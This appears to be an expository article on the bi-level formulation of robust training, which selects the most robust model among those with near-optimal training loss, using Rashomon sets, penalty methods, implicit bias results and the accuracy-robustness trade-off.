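# Choosing the most robust model among those that train almost equally well: the bi-level formulation

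## Why does it matter which of several equally good models training returns?

The bi-level formulation of robust training is a way of choosing among machine-learning models that fit their training data about equally well. It first requires every candidate to meet the training objective, then selects for robustness, the ability of a model to keep giving good answers while somebody tries to make it fail.

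A large neural network has so many adjustable parameters that its training data rarely determine them all, so several different models can often fit the data almost equally well. Ordinary training returns one of these models regardless of how well it resists attacks. Two of them can score the same on everything the developers measured during training and still perform differently under attack.

### Training and its many minimisers

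A model of this kind is a function with adjustable numbers, its weights. Write θ for the whole list of weights and Φ(θ, x) for the answer that the model gives to an input x. Training starts from N examples, each an input xᵢ together with the right answer yᵢ. A function ℓ measures how far an answer lies from the right one, and the training loss is the average over the examples:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(Φ(θ, xᵢ), yᵢ)

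A minimiser is a setting of the weights at which the loss L is lowest. Gradient descent, the basic method of looking for one, starts from some initial weights and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. Practical versions estimate that direction from a small random sample of examples at each step.

A model with two weights and one training example shows that the best weights need not be unique. The model multiplies its input by both weights, so Φ(θ, x) = θ₁θ₂x, and the example pairs the input 1 with the correct output 1. With squared error, the loss is (1 − θ₁θ₂)². Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues (2025) use this function to illustrate gradient descent in *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks*. The loss is zero at (1, 1), (2, 0.5), (10, 0.1) and everywhere else on the curve θ₁θ₂ = 1. A successful training run ends somewhere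 on that curve, and the starting point and step sizes determine where.

The same thing happens in large models. To fit N examples exactly, when each answer consists of q numbers, the weights must satisfy qN equations. Each equation normally removes one dimension of freedom, so a model with D weights has D − qN dimensions left. For example, a network with a million weights, trained on 50,000 examples with ten numbers in each answer, would have half a million dimensions left. Models with D greater than qN are called overparameterised.

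Cooper (2018) proved in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* that the settings with zero loss form a smooth surface of the dimension expected from this count, possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the data. The theorem allows the surface to be empty, so Cooper separately proved that zero-loss settings exist for feedforward networks (those that pass information in one direction, layer by layer) whose last internal layer has at least as many units as there are examples. That proof assumes a particular smooth kind of unit. Cooper also reported that, when each answer is a single number, the loss at a typical point on the surface curves upward in N directions and has no curvature in the other D − N.

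The count does not apply to every model. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes today's foundation models as having billions of weights and training on trillions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. For these models, the equations outnumber the weights. An exact fit is then generically impossible, and Chemnitz and colleagues point out that the lowest point of the loss is generically unique. If only exact minimisers counted, there would be nothing to choose between, but nobody needs the exact minimum.

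### The near-optimal set

Suppose a developer will accept any model whose training loss exceeds the lowest possible value by no more than a tolerance ε. The acceptable models then form the near-optimal set:

R(ε) = { θ : L(θ) ≤ min L + ε }

At ε = 0 the set contains only the exact minimisers. Any positive ε adds a small region around each of them, in every direction, because the loss changes continuously with the weights. So there is some choice of weights even when the minimiser is unique, and the size of the region depends on how steeply the loss rises. Some losses, such as cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, approach zero but never reach it on data that the model can fit perfectly. In that case min L stands for the value that the loss approaches, and the set would be empty without a positive ε.

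Researchers also call R(ε) the Rashomon set. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses tell very different stories about the same incident. The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) used the term "Rashomon Effect" for the situation in which many different models have about the same error. His easiest example was linear regression. There are about 140,000 ways to pick five variables from 30, and many of the resulting equations will generally come within one per cent of the best fit. Each implies a different set of important variables. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, studied the near-optimal models together and named the collection a Rashomon set. They measured the tolerance from a reference model, which need not be the best one, and defined the set both for the loss on the sample and for the expected loss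 on the population. The bi-level formulation uses the sample version because a developer can compute the training loss but not the expected loss.

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, recommend a tolerance ε small enough that the extra loss has little or no practical effect on predictions, for instance much smaller than the gap between a model's error on training data and on fresh data. Within that limit, they recommend making ε as large as possible, because that leaves more models to choose from. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, put the typical loss of accuracy at one to three per cent. Some researchers instead set ε as a percentage of the lowest loss, but this makes ε zero for an overparameterised model that fits its data exactly, because the lowest loss is then zero.

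Researchers proposed choosing among almost equally good models for other qualities before they applied the idea to robustness. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) mentions interpretability, fairness and agreement with a causal hypothesis as qualities a user might look for in such models.

A problem can have many near-optimal models for two reasons. The first is noise, to which Rudin (2025) traces the effect in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*. When chance partly decides the outcome, as in predicting who will commit another crime, no model can do very well and many do about equally well. Rudin expects less of this in tasks such as recognising a chair in a photograph, where the input determines the answer. The second reason is surplus weights, which are enough for Cooper's count even without noise. But Cooper counts settings of the weights,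 and different settings may compute the same function, so a huge near-optimal set does not prove that the models behave differently. In the extreme case of the two-weight model, there are infinitely many minimisers, and all of them compute Φ(x) = x.

### Two classifiers that training cannot tell apart

Often, though, the functions do differ, and they can differ on inputs very close to a training example. For example, a classifier might be trained to label numbers as A or B, with 1 and 2 as examples of A and 6 and 7 as examples of B. One classifier switches from A to B at 4, and another switches at 5.9. Both label all four examples correctly, so a loss that counts mistakes is zero for both. But if the example 6 is moved to 5.8, the first classifier still labels it B, while the second labels it A.

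A loss of this kind cannot prefer the first classifier, because no training example lies between 2 and 6. More generally, UK AISI point out that training data determine a model's behaviour only on a narrow range of inputs, and infinitely many functions match the data there but differ elsewhere. With harmless users this might matter little, since few inputs may ever fall between 4 and 5.9, but an attacker can deliberately choose one that does. This is why UK AISI hold that arguments about average behaviour give little assurance when somebody can force a model into a rare but unsafe state.

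### Attacks and threat models

An attack is a deliberate change to something a model depends on, made to spoil its behaviour. A threat model specifies what the attacker can change, by how much, and with what knowledge. Without one, "robust" has no definite meaning. If the attacker can shift an input by at most 0.05, both classifiers above are safe on all their examples. If the limit is 0.5, only the first is safe, and if it is 3, neither is.

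When an input consists of many numbers, we need a way to measure the size of a change to it. Hsu and colleagues write the altered input as x + δ and require ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ η, where η is the attacker's budget and p determines the norm used to measure δ. With p = 2, the norm is ordinary straight-line distance. With p = ∞, it is the largest change to any single number, which suits an attacker who alters every pixel of an image a little. With p = 0, it is the count of numbers that change. A model that holds up well under one norm can do badly under another.

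*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attackers by how much they know about the system. White-box attackers know everything about it, black-box attackers know little or nothing but may be able to send it queries, and grey-box attackers fall in between. Few real attackers know everything. Researchers study the white-box case mainly because it tests a system against the worst adversary it could face.

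Given a threat model, a robustness criterion assigns a number to each setting of the weights for comparing models. The number might be the highest loss that any permitted change can cause, or the size of the smallest change that succeeds, which is 2 and 0.1 for the two classifiers above.

Four targets matter most for what follows.

An attacker can leave the model unchanged and alter its input. Vassilev and colleagues call this evasion, and the altered input is an adversarial example. One well-known case is a stop sign altered so that a vision system classifies it as a speed limit sign. With a language model, the attacker can write the whole prompt or use prompt injection, which hides an instruction in a document that the model processes for someone else.

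An attacker with a copy of the model, or with access to its supply chain, can edit **the weights** directly or train them further. Anyone who downloads a model with public weights can do this. The attacker's budget is then the distance between the old and new weights, or the amount of extra training.

In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies examples before training begins. In a backdoor attack, the attacker does this to plant a pattern in the data, then gives the trained model an input that contains the pattern. Poisoning complicates the bi-level formulation because changing the examples changes the training loss L, and therefore which models meet the requirement of being near-optimal.

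Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a system that repeatedly observes its situation, chooses an action by a learned rule (its policy) and receives a reward. Training aims to collect as much reward as possible over time, and the loss is the negative of that reward. Rudin and colleagues give the example of a system that manages type 1 diabetes by choosing insulin doses based on glucose readings and other facts about the patient. Someone who falsified the readings could cause a wrong dose without touching the policy or the patient. The wrong dose would also change the patient's later readings, so the harm can build up over many steps, which cannot happen with a single photograph.

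Vassilev and colleagues also cover privacy attacks, which extract information about the training data or the model. These are a separate problem, since the model may still answer correctly during such an attack.

### Where the freedom should go depends on the attack

In the two-weight model, whether it matters which minimiser the developer picks depends on the threat model. If the attacker alters the input, the choice makes no difference. Every minimiser computes the same function, so a change of δ in the input always changes the answer by δ.

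Now suppose that an attacker can move the pair of weights by a distance of 0.01 in any direction. At (1, 1), the most harmful move raises the loss from zero to about 0.0002. At (10, 0.1), the most harmful move adds nearly all of the 0.01 to the second weight, which the first weight then multiplies by ten. The loss rises to about 0.01, fifty times as much as at (1, 1), even though the two models started with the same training loss. A developer who fears tampering with the weights should therefore choose (1, 1), but tests on altered inputs alone would not reveal the difference, because the two original models give the same answer to every possible input.

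## How is the choice written as a two-level optimisation problem?

To turn the choice between (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) into a mathematical problem, write U(θ) for the robustness criterion, with its sign chosen so that lower values mean more robust models. The problem is then:

minimise U(θ) subject to θ ∈ argmin L

Here argmin L is the set of all weights that minimise the training loss L. Finding this set is the lower-level problem. The upper-level problem is to choose a member of it using the criterion U.

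In the two-weight model, argmin L is the curve θ₁θ₂ = 1. An attacker who moves the weights by 0.01 from a point on the curve can raise the loss to about 0.0001 × (θ₁² + θ₂²). If U is this value, the solutions are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the points on the curve where U is lowest.

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Penalty-based Methods for Simple Bilevel Optimization under Hölderian Error Bounds*, write the requirement as an inequality, L(θ) − min L ≤ 0. Replacing the zero with a tolerance ε gives the relaxed form:

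minimise U(θ) subject to L(θ) ≤ min L + ε

The candidates are now the models in the near-optimal set R(ε). Developers of large models need this relaxed form because gradient descent usually gets close to the minimum without reaching it.

### Simple and general bi-level problems

Both levels of the problem above concern the same variable, the weights θ, whereas general bi-level problems have a separate variable for each level. *Disciplined Bilevel Programming* (2026) writes the general form as minimising F(x, y) subject to y ∈ S(x), where S(x) is the set of solutions y to a lower-level problem that depends on x.

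The standard example in machine learning is hyperparameter tuning, which *Bilevel Learning*, by Grazzi, Pontil and colleagues, describes as a two-level problem. Hyperparameters are settings that a developer fixes before training, such as the strength of a penalty on large weights. They form the upper variable x, and the weights form the lower variable y. The lower level trains the weights under the given settings. The upper level searches for the settings whose trained model has the lowest loss on separate validation data. A stronger penalty changes the training problem, and therefore which weights solve it.

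In robust selection, nothing at the upper level changes L, so the set of candidates stays the same. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *An Accelerated Gradient Method for Convex Smooth Simple Bilevel Optimization*, explain that researchers say "simple bilevel problem" to mark this difference. Simple problems can still be hard to solve. Cao and colleagues say the main difficulty is that nobody has an explicit description of the candidate set. A developer can check whether given weights have a low training loss but cannot list all the weights that do.

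If several y solve the lower-level problem for the same x, the formulation must also specify which one to use. *Disciplined Bilevel Programming* adopts the optimistic convention, which takes the one with the lowest F. The simple problem stated here is also optimistic, since it assumes the developer can pick any candidate.

### The lower level has priority

Despite its name, the lower-level problem comes first. A model outside the candidate set is inadmissible however robust it is.

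Swapping the levels would mean minimising L(θ) subject to θ ∈ argmin U. In the earlier task of labelling 1 and 2 as A and 6 and 7 as B, let U be minus the smallest input change that alters an answer. A classifier that labels every number A, or one that labels every number B, is then perfectly robust, because no change to the input alters its answer. These two classifiers would be the only candidates, and each gets half the examples wrong. The classifier that switches at 4 would be excluded, even though it gets every example right.

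Which objective belongs in the lower level depends on the purpose. In *BLUR*, Reisizadeh, Jia and colleagues (2025) apply the simple bi-level problem to unlearning, the removal of chosen knowledge from a trained language model. Their lower-level objective is the forget loss, which is low when the model no longer has that knowledge. Their upper-level criterion is the retain loss, the model's error on material it should still handle well. They argue that removal must come first because privacy law or ethics can make incomplete removal unacceptable. In *Ofmu*, Asif and Amiri (2026) likewise restore the model's usefulness in an outer minimisation step.

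In unlearning, the safety objective is at the lower level, whereas in robust training it is at the upper level. A model that produces only nonsense has also forgotten the unwanted knowledge, but this is a problem only if no useful model has forgotten as much, because otherwise minimising the retain loss selects the useful one. Reisizadeh and colleagues considered the opposite order and rejected it, both on conceptual grounds and because it did poorly in their numerical tests.

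### An example with one weight

Reisizadeh and colleagues compare the bi-level problem with a weighted sum in an example that has a single weight θ:

L(θ) = |θ − 1| + |θ + 1|, U(θ) = (θ − 2)²

L equals 2 from −1 to 1 and rises with slope 2 on either side. U is lowest at θ = 2, which is not a minimiser of L. The nearest minimiser of L is θ = 1, so the bi-level solution is θ = 1, with U = 1. If the levels were swapped, the solution would be θ = 2, the only minimiser of U, and L would be 4.

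A weighted sum combines both losses into one objective, U(θ) + λL(θ), with a fixed weight λ. To the right of 1, L equals 2θ, so the objective is (θ − 2)² + 2λθ, which has zero slope at θ = 2 − λ. If λ is below 1, this point is to the right of 1 and is the minimum. If λ is 1 or more, the objective rises everywhere to the right of 1. It also falls from −1 to 1, because L is constant there and U is falling. The minimum is then exactly θ = 1, the bi-level solution.

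Reisizadeh and colleagues correctly observe that the two problems are not equivalent for every λ, but they wrongly add that the solution can be any value from −1 to 1 as λ goes to infinity. All these values have the same L, so U still determines which of them is best, however large λ is. Reisizadeh, Jia and colleagues (2026) kept the remark in the published version of *BLUR*. Their notation can also confuse readers, because λ multiplies the lower-level loss in this example but the upper-level loss in their general formula for unlearning, so a large λ has opposite meanings in the two places.

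### When a weighted sum is exact

The example shows that a weighted sum with a finite weight can give exactly the bi-level solution. Friedlander and Tseng (2006), in *Exact Regularization of Convex Programs*, found the condition for this in convex problems. A function is convex if the line segment between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points.

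Their condition is that the bi-level problem has a Lagrange multiplier, a finite number such that leaving the set of minimisers never lowers U by more than that number times the increase in the training loss L. In the example, moving from 1 to 1 + t lowers U by 2t − t² and raises L by 2t. If the multiplier is 1, the weighted increase in L exceeds the reduction in U. For any smaller value, the reduction in U is greater when t is small enough. The smallest multiplier is therefore 1, and the weighted sum is exact for every λ of at least 1.

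Chen and colleagues give a sufficient condition that does not require knowing the solution. It applies when L rises at least in proportion to the distance from its minimisers, a property known as weak sharp minima. Their guarantee for the example starts at λ = 3 instead of 1. This threshold is higher because it uses the steepest slope of U anywhere in the set, which is 6 at θ = −1, while the slope at the solution is 2.

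Friedlander (2005), in *Exact regularization of linear programs*, proved that linear programs, which have a linear objective and linear constraints, always allow an exact weighted sum for a broad class of upper-level criteria. This extended a 1979 result by Mangasarian and Meyer. If the constraints are curved, the weighted sum may not be exact even when the lower-level objective is linear. Friedlander and Tseng give an example with three variables in which the weighted sum's solution approaches the bi-level solution but differs from it at every finite weight.

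For general bi-level problems, however, exact penalties usually fail because the feasible set can be non-convex and even consist of separate pieces (Schmidt, 2026, *A Gentle and Incomplete Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*).

### Smooth training losses

The weighted sum in the example is exact because L has a kink at θ = 1, where its slope jumps from 0 to 2. Now replace L with the squared distance from θ to the interval from −1 to 1. The minimisers are the same, and the bi-level solution is still θ = 1. But to the right of 1 the weighted sum is now (θ − 2)² + λ(θ − 1)², and its minimum is at

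θ = 1 + 1/(1 + λ)

This is greater than 1 for every finite λ.

| Weight λ on L | Solution with the kinked L | Solution with the squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 99 | 1 | 1.01 |

For any smooth training loss L, convex or not, minimising the weighted sum can end exactly at a minimiser of L only if the gradient of U is also zero there. The gradient of L (its slope in every direction) is zero at that point, and multiplying it by λ leaves it zero. If U still slopes downward in some direction, a small step that way lowers the weighted sum.

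For example, in the two-weight model, let U be θ₁² + θ₂², which ranks the minimisers by how much tampering can raise their loss. For λ above 1, the weighted sum is smallest when θ₁θ₂ = 1 − 1/λ. With λ = 10, both weights are about 0.949, and the model outputs 0.9 when the correct output is 1.

The same fact affects the conditions that Reisizadeh and colleagues set for a solution. Their 2025 version requires the gradient of L to be zero and, for some number ζ, the gradient of U plus ζ times the gradient of L to be zero. Together these conditions force the gradient of U to be zero, so no θ satisfies them in the squared-distance example. The 2026 version only requires both quantities to be small, and the point 1 + 1/(1 + ζ) satisfies this once ζ is large enough.

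### How much a small tolerance can buy

Missing the exact minimiser may be an advantage if a developer is willing to accept slightly higher training loss. In the squared-distance example, a tolerance of ε = 0.01 admits every θ up to 1.1. Moving from the exact minimiser to θ = 1.1 raises the lower-level loss by 0.01 and reduces the upper-level loss U from 1 to 0.81.

The fall in U is even larger relative to the tolerance when the tolerance is smaller. With ε = 0.0001, the solution is θ = 1.01 and U falls by 0.0199, about 200 times the tolerance. In general, the solution is 1 + √ε, and √ε is much larger than ε when ε is small. For the same reason, no Lagrange multiplier exists. However large a finite weight we put on L, some small departure from θ = 1 lowers U by more than it raises the weighted L. With the kinked L, by contrast, a tolerance of 0.01 allows θ only up to 1.005, and U falls by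 just under 0.01.

Chen and colleagues prove a general limit on this gain for convex problems. Suppose that there are numbers α ≥ 1 and ρ > 0 such that, for every θ,

(distance from θ to argmin L)^α ≤ ρ(L(θ) − min L)

If s is the steepest slope of U on argmin L, a tolerance of ε can lower U by at most s(ρε)^(1/α). The kinked loss has α = 1 and the squared distance has α = 2. A flatter loss lets the same tolerance lower U further. If the loss were the fourth power of the distance, a tolerance of 0.01 would admit θ = 1.32 and cut U by more than half.

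The limit is an upper bound, and the actual gain can be zero. If U were (θ − 0.5)², the solution would be 0.5 with or without a tolerance. Cao and colleagues also note that a point outside the exact solution set can have a lower U than the true solution. This is an error if the goal is to solve the exact problem, so they define a stricter kind of accuracy that limits it, but a developer who chose the tolerance deliberately relaxed the problem in order to find such points.

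But U has to measure robustness throughout R(ε), and a convenient substitute may measure it only at exact minimisers. In the two-weight model, minimising θ₁² + θ₂² with ε = 0.01 again gives weights of about 0.949, which use up the whole tolerance. An attacker who can move these weights by 0.01 can raise the loss to about 0.013, over sixty times the 0.0002 possible at (1, 1). If U were the highest loss after tampering, the solution would stay very close to (1, 1).

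### Weighted sums, constraints, strict priorities and worst cases

Many studies of robust training use a different formulation, which sometimes has the same solutions.

**Weighted sums** can match the relaxed problem as well as the exact one. In the squared-distance example, λ = 9 and ε = 0.01 both give θ = 1.1. But the developer has to find the matching weight, and without convexity there may be none. Suppose there are only three models to choose from:

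| Model | Training loss L | Robustness criterion U |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.02 | 0 |

With ε = 0.01, the bi-level solution is B. In the weighted sum, B scores better than A only if λ is below 40, and better than C only if λ is above 60, so no weight selects B.

**Constrained problems** minimise one objective while keeping another within a fixed limit. Minimising U subject to L(θ) ≤ c is the same as the relaxed bi-level problem if c = min L + ε. The practical difference is that a developer can choose c without knowing min L, but if c is lower than min L, no model qualifies.

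A developer can also put the limit on robustness and minimise L subject to U(θ) ≤ c. This problem has the same solutions as the exact bi-level problem if c is the lowest value of U among the exact minimisers of L. If c is lower, every model that meets the limit has a training loss above the minimum.

**Lexicographic objectives** are ranked in strict order, just as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter, then their second. With two objectives and no tolerance, this is the simple bi-level problem, and Chen and colleagues list lexicographic optimisation among its applications. A tolerance loosens the order by treating all models in R(ε) as equally good at the training task, so the developer will accept the full extra loss of ε for even a tiny improvement in U. A third objective can break ties, for instance by choosing the model with the lowest training loss among those that are equally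 robust.

**Min-max objectives** minimise the loss under the worst permitted attack. For altered inputs with a budget of η, the objective is

minimise (1/N) Σᵢ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ η of ℓ(Φ(θ, xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

This objective does not separately require a low loss on the unaltered examples. But suppose that U is this same worst-case loss, losses are never negative, and some model brings U down to zero. Changing nothing is one of the allowed alterations, so that model also has zero training loss. The min-max problem and the exact bi-level problem then have the same solutions. For the four numbers above, with a budget of 0.5 and a loss that counts mistakes, both lead to a classifier that switches from A to B between 2.5 and 5.5.

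The min-max objective and the exact bi-level problem can disagree when no model withstands every attack. Suppose the budget is 3 and the examples of A are 1 and 3.5 instead of 1 and 2. Any switching point that labels all four examples correctly leaves three of them open to attack. Switching at 6.6 mislabels the example 6 even without an attack, but an attacker can then cause only one more mistake, for a total of two. The min-max objective therefore favours 6.6, while the exact bi-level problem excludes it.

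A method described as bi-level may choose among near-optimal models or optimise a min-max objective. Grazzi and colleagues describe adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs, as a bi-level problem in which the learner moves first and the attacker responds. The lower-level variable there is the attack, so the objective is min-max. In their account of data poisoning, the attacker moves first by corrupting the training data, and the learner responds by training on it. Schmidt reports that a participant in a 2022 seminar remarked that robust optimisation "is just a special case of bilevel optimization".

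### Where the formulation comes from

The simple bi-level problem is much older than its use for robustness. Cao and colleagues trace it to a technique that Tikhonov and Arsenin published in 1977 for problems with many solutions. The technique adds a second objective with a small weight, then shrinks that weight towards zero so that the solutions approach the original solution that is best by the second objective. The second objective is usually the squared length of the solution, the same θ₁² + θ₂² that ranks the minimisers of the two-weight model.

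Friedlander and Tseng called the task of choosing among the minimisers the "selection problem". Samadi, Burbano and Yousefian (2023), in *Achieving optimal complexity guarantees for a class of bilevel convex optimization problems*, say that simple bi-level optimisation is also called "the optimal solution selection problem". They mention uses in image processing, portfolio selection and overparameterised machine learning.

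Grazzi and colleagues trace bi-level optimisation to economics, in Heinrich von Stackelberg's 1934 thesis on markets where one firm moves first and another responds. Bracken and McGill brought such problems into mathematical optimisation in 1973, with military applications. Kristin Bennett and colleagues made the connection to machine learning explicit in papers on hyperparameter tuning published between 2006 and 2010.

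Most of the theory of simple bi-level problems assumes L is convex, which makes the set of its minimisers convex too. Neural networks generally violate this assumption, and even the two-weight model does. The points (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both have zero loss, but the loss at their midpoint, (1.25, 1.25), is about 0.32. The guarantees of Friedlander and Tseng and of Chen and colleagues therefore do not automatically apply to the models developers train.

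## Does a robust near-optimal model exist, and would ordinary training find it?

Solving the bi-level problem is worth the effort only if R(ε) contains a robust model that ordinary training would miss. If every model in R(ε) is fragile, the upper level can only pick the least fragile one, and if ordinary training already finds a robust model, the upper level is unnecessary.

### Models that differ only in their random seed

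D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, tested how much ordinary training leaves to chance. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. These models resemble the members of R(ε), but D'Amour and colleagues compared held-out accuracy rather than training loss.

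They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The runs differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and other chance elements of training. They also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger model that was then among the most accurate, varying only the final stage of its training. They tested all the copies on heavily damaged photographs and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings.

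| Test images | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied about twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on damaged ones, and its accuracy on one kind of damage did not reliably predict its accuracy on another.

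However, random damage differs from an attack, and changing the seed explores only a small part of the near-optimal set. Even a ResNet-50 copy two standard deviations above the mean would classify only about a quarter of the pixelated images correctly. Training many copies with different seeds and keeping the most robust one is therefore a weak substitute for an upper-level criterion.

D'Amour and colleagues also analysed a case closer to an attack, using simple networks with a random, fixed first layer and a trained second layer. For any such network, they could find a small shift of the inputs that roughly tripled its error but barely affected an equally accurate network with a different first layer. This is one argument for deploying several different near-optimal models together. But every network had such a shift, so a white-box attacker could defeat any single network the developer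 picked.

### Why gradient descent can end at a fragile network

For some networks, mathematicians can prove that ordinary training misses the robust solutions. The proofs concern two-layer networks of the form

Φ(θ, x) = Σⱼ vⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

Each term is a unit that outputs zero unless its input wⱼ·x + bⱼ is positive. The sign of the total is the predicted label, +1 or −1. Training uses the exponential or logistic loss and gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

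Lyu and Li, and Ji and Telgarsky, had already worked out where such training leads. Once the network classifies every example correctly with a low enough loss, its weights grow without limit, but their direction approaches a stationary point of this problem:

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢΦ(θ, xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i

A stationary point satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum but may not be a minimum. The problem has the same form as the bi-level formulation. Ordinary training thus has an upper-level criterion that nobody chose, a preference for short weight vectors, which researchers call an implicit bias.

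Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, illustrate why short weights can mean poor robustness. Suppose there are 10,000 examples with 10,000 numbers each. Example i has 100 in position i and zeros elsewhere, and half the examples have each label. Two networks with one unit per example both fit the data exactly:

- In the robust network, unit j computes max(0, 2xⱼ·x/10,000 − 1).
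- In the fragile network, unit j computes max(0, xⱼ·x/10,000).

Each network multiplies unit j by the label yⱼ and adds up the results. In the robust network, only unit i is on at example i, and the −1 keeps the others well below their switching point. No perturbation shorter than 50 can change the predicted label. In the fragile network, all the other units are exactly at their switching point. Adding 0.04 to each of the 5,000 positions that belong to the opposite label slightly turns on 5,000 opposing units, which together move the output from 1 to −1. This perturbation has length 2.8. Yet the fragile network has only about half the squared weight length, so it ranks higher under the implicit criterion.

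Vardi and colleagues prove a general version for inputs of length √d, where d is the number of numbers in each input. If p is the largest inner product (in absolute value) between two different training inputs, the theorem requires

N ≤ (d + 1) / (3(p + 1))

The examples must be few and nearly orthogonal. A sufficiently wide robust network then withstands input changes of length proportional to √d. But if each label has a fixed share of the examples, every stationary point of the short-weights problem gives a network that a change of order √(d/N) can defeat. When N is proportional to d, the length of this change stays bounded as d grows.

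The proof uses the fact that, at a stationary point, each unit's weights are a combination of the training inputs. Multiplying every training input by its label and summing the results gives a direction that is aligned with every unit that raises the output and opposed to every unit that lowers it. Starting from a +1 example, a step against this direction cannot increase the contribution of the units that raise the output. A long enough step first brings all the units that lower the output to their switching point, and then increases their combined downward contribution by at least 2. Vardi and colleagues show that the output on each training example is exactly 1 or −1, so this is enough to flip its sign.

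The same change, added to some training examples and subtracted from others, makes the network misclassify all of them. It also fools every other network that gradient flow could reach on those data, whatever the network's width or starting point. In this setting, retraining with new seeds would never find the robust network.

In experiments on artificial data, Vardi and colleagues found the same weakness with many more examples than the theorem allows. Varying the network's width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference.

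The theorem covers only attacks on the training examples. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, proved a similar result for fresh inputs. Their data form k clusters, each with a single label, whose centres have length √d and are nearly at right angles to each other. With enough examples from each cluster, the trained network classifies fresh inputs accurately, but a change of order √(d/k) flips its prediction on almost all of them. A network with one unit per cluster is just as accurate and withstands changes of size up to √d/8. The trained network is less robust because it reacts to changes in the directions of all k clusters, while the other reacts only to the cluster the input belongs to. If the clusters are tight, even copying the label of the nearest training example is more robust than using the trained network.

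In these settings R(ε) contains a robust network for every positive ε. Multiplying all the weights of a two-layer network by √7 multiplies its output by 7 without changing any predicted label. In the 10,000-example illustration, this reduces the robust network's exponential loss to e⁻⁷, or about 0.0009, and a larger factor would make it arbitrarily small. A criterion that measured the smallest successful attack could therefore select the robust network with a negligible increase in training loss. Frei and colleagues and Vardi and colleagues proved this for two-layer networks on special data, and deeper networks may behave differently.

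### Must a robust classifier be less accurate?

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task in which no classifier is both robust and highly accurate. One strong feature equals the label (+1 or −1) 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. The many weak features, say 10,000, are each normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0.03 times the label. A single weak feature barely predicts the label, but the sign of the average of all 10,000 matches it 99.9% of the time.

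An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can turn a mean of 0.03 into −0.03. The average is then wrong 99.9% of the time. Such a small change cannot alter the sign of the strong feature, but anyone who relies on that feature alone is right only 95% of the time. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier is wrong on a share δ of ordinary inputs, its accuracy under attack is at most 19δ:

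| Accuracy on ordinary inputs | Highest possible accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 99% | 19% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

More data would not help, because the conflict between ordinary and robust accuracy comes from the task itself. Over this range, each percentage point of ordinary accuracy the developer gives up raises the upper bound on robust accuracy by 19 points.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into the error on ordinary inputs and the error from inputs that the model gets right but that lie too close to a class boundary. Both parts could be zero, so the split does not itself imply a conflict between accuracy and robustness. Their training method, TRADES, minimises a weighted sum of two terms, one for each part.

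Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that both parts can be small for common image collections. In CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 0.212 in some pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual attack changes each pixel by at most 0.031. If two classes are at least 2r apart and a classifier assigns each input to the nearest class, no change smaller than r to a member of either class will alter its answer. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, over three times the usual attack. The task of Tsipras and colleagues has no such gap because its normal distributions overlap, and their theorem applies only to attacks at least as large as the distance between the two class means.

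But Yang and colleagues measured distances between the images in a dataset, while their classifier needs the distance to every possible image of a class. A new photograph of a cat may be far from every dog image in the training set and still be closer to one of them than to any cat image. The separation therefore guarantees that some robust classifier makes no mistakes on the training images, but not that any robust classifier is accurate on new images. Yang and colleagues did build proof-of-concept networks that are both accurate and robust on some of the datasets.

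In their CIFAR-10 experiments, adversarial training, which uses a min-max objective, produced a network that correctly classified 99.8% of ordinary training images and about 93% of attacked ones. On test images, the figures fell to 83.5% and 43.5%. An ordinarily trained network got 93.8% of ordinary test images right and none of the attacked ones. The robust network's error rate on ordinary training images was within 0.2 percentage points of the best possible, and nearly all of its loss in accuracy appeared on test images.

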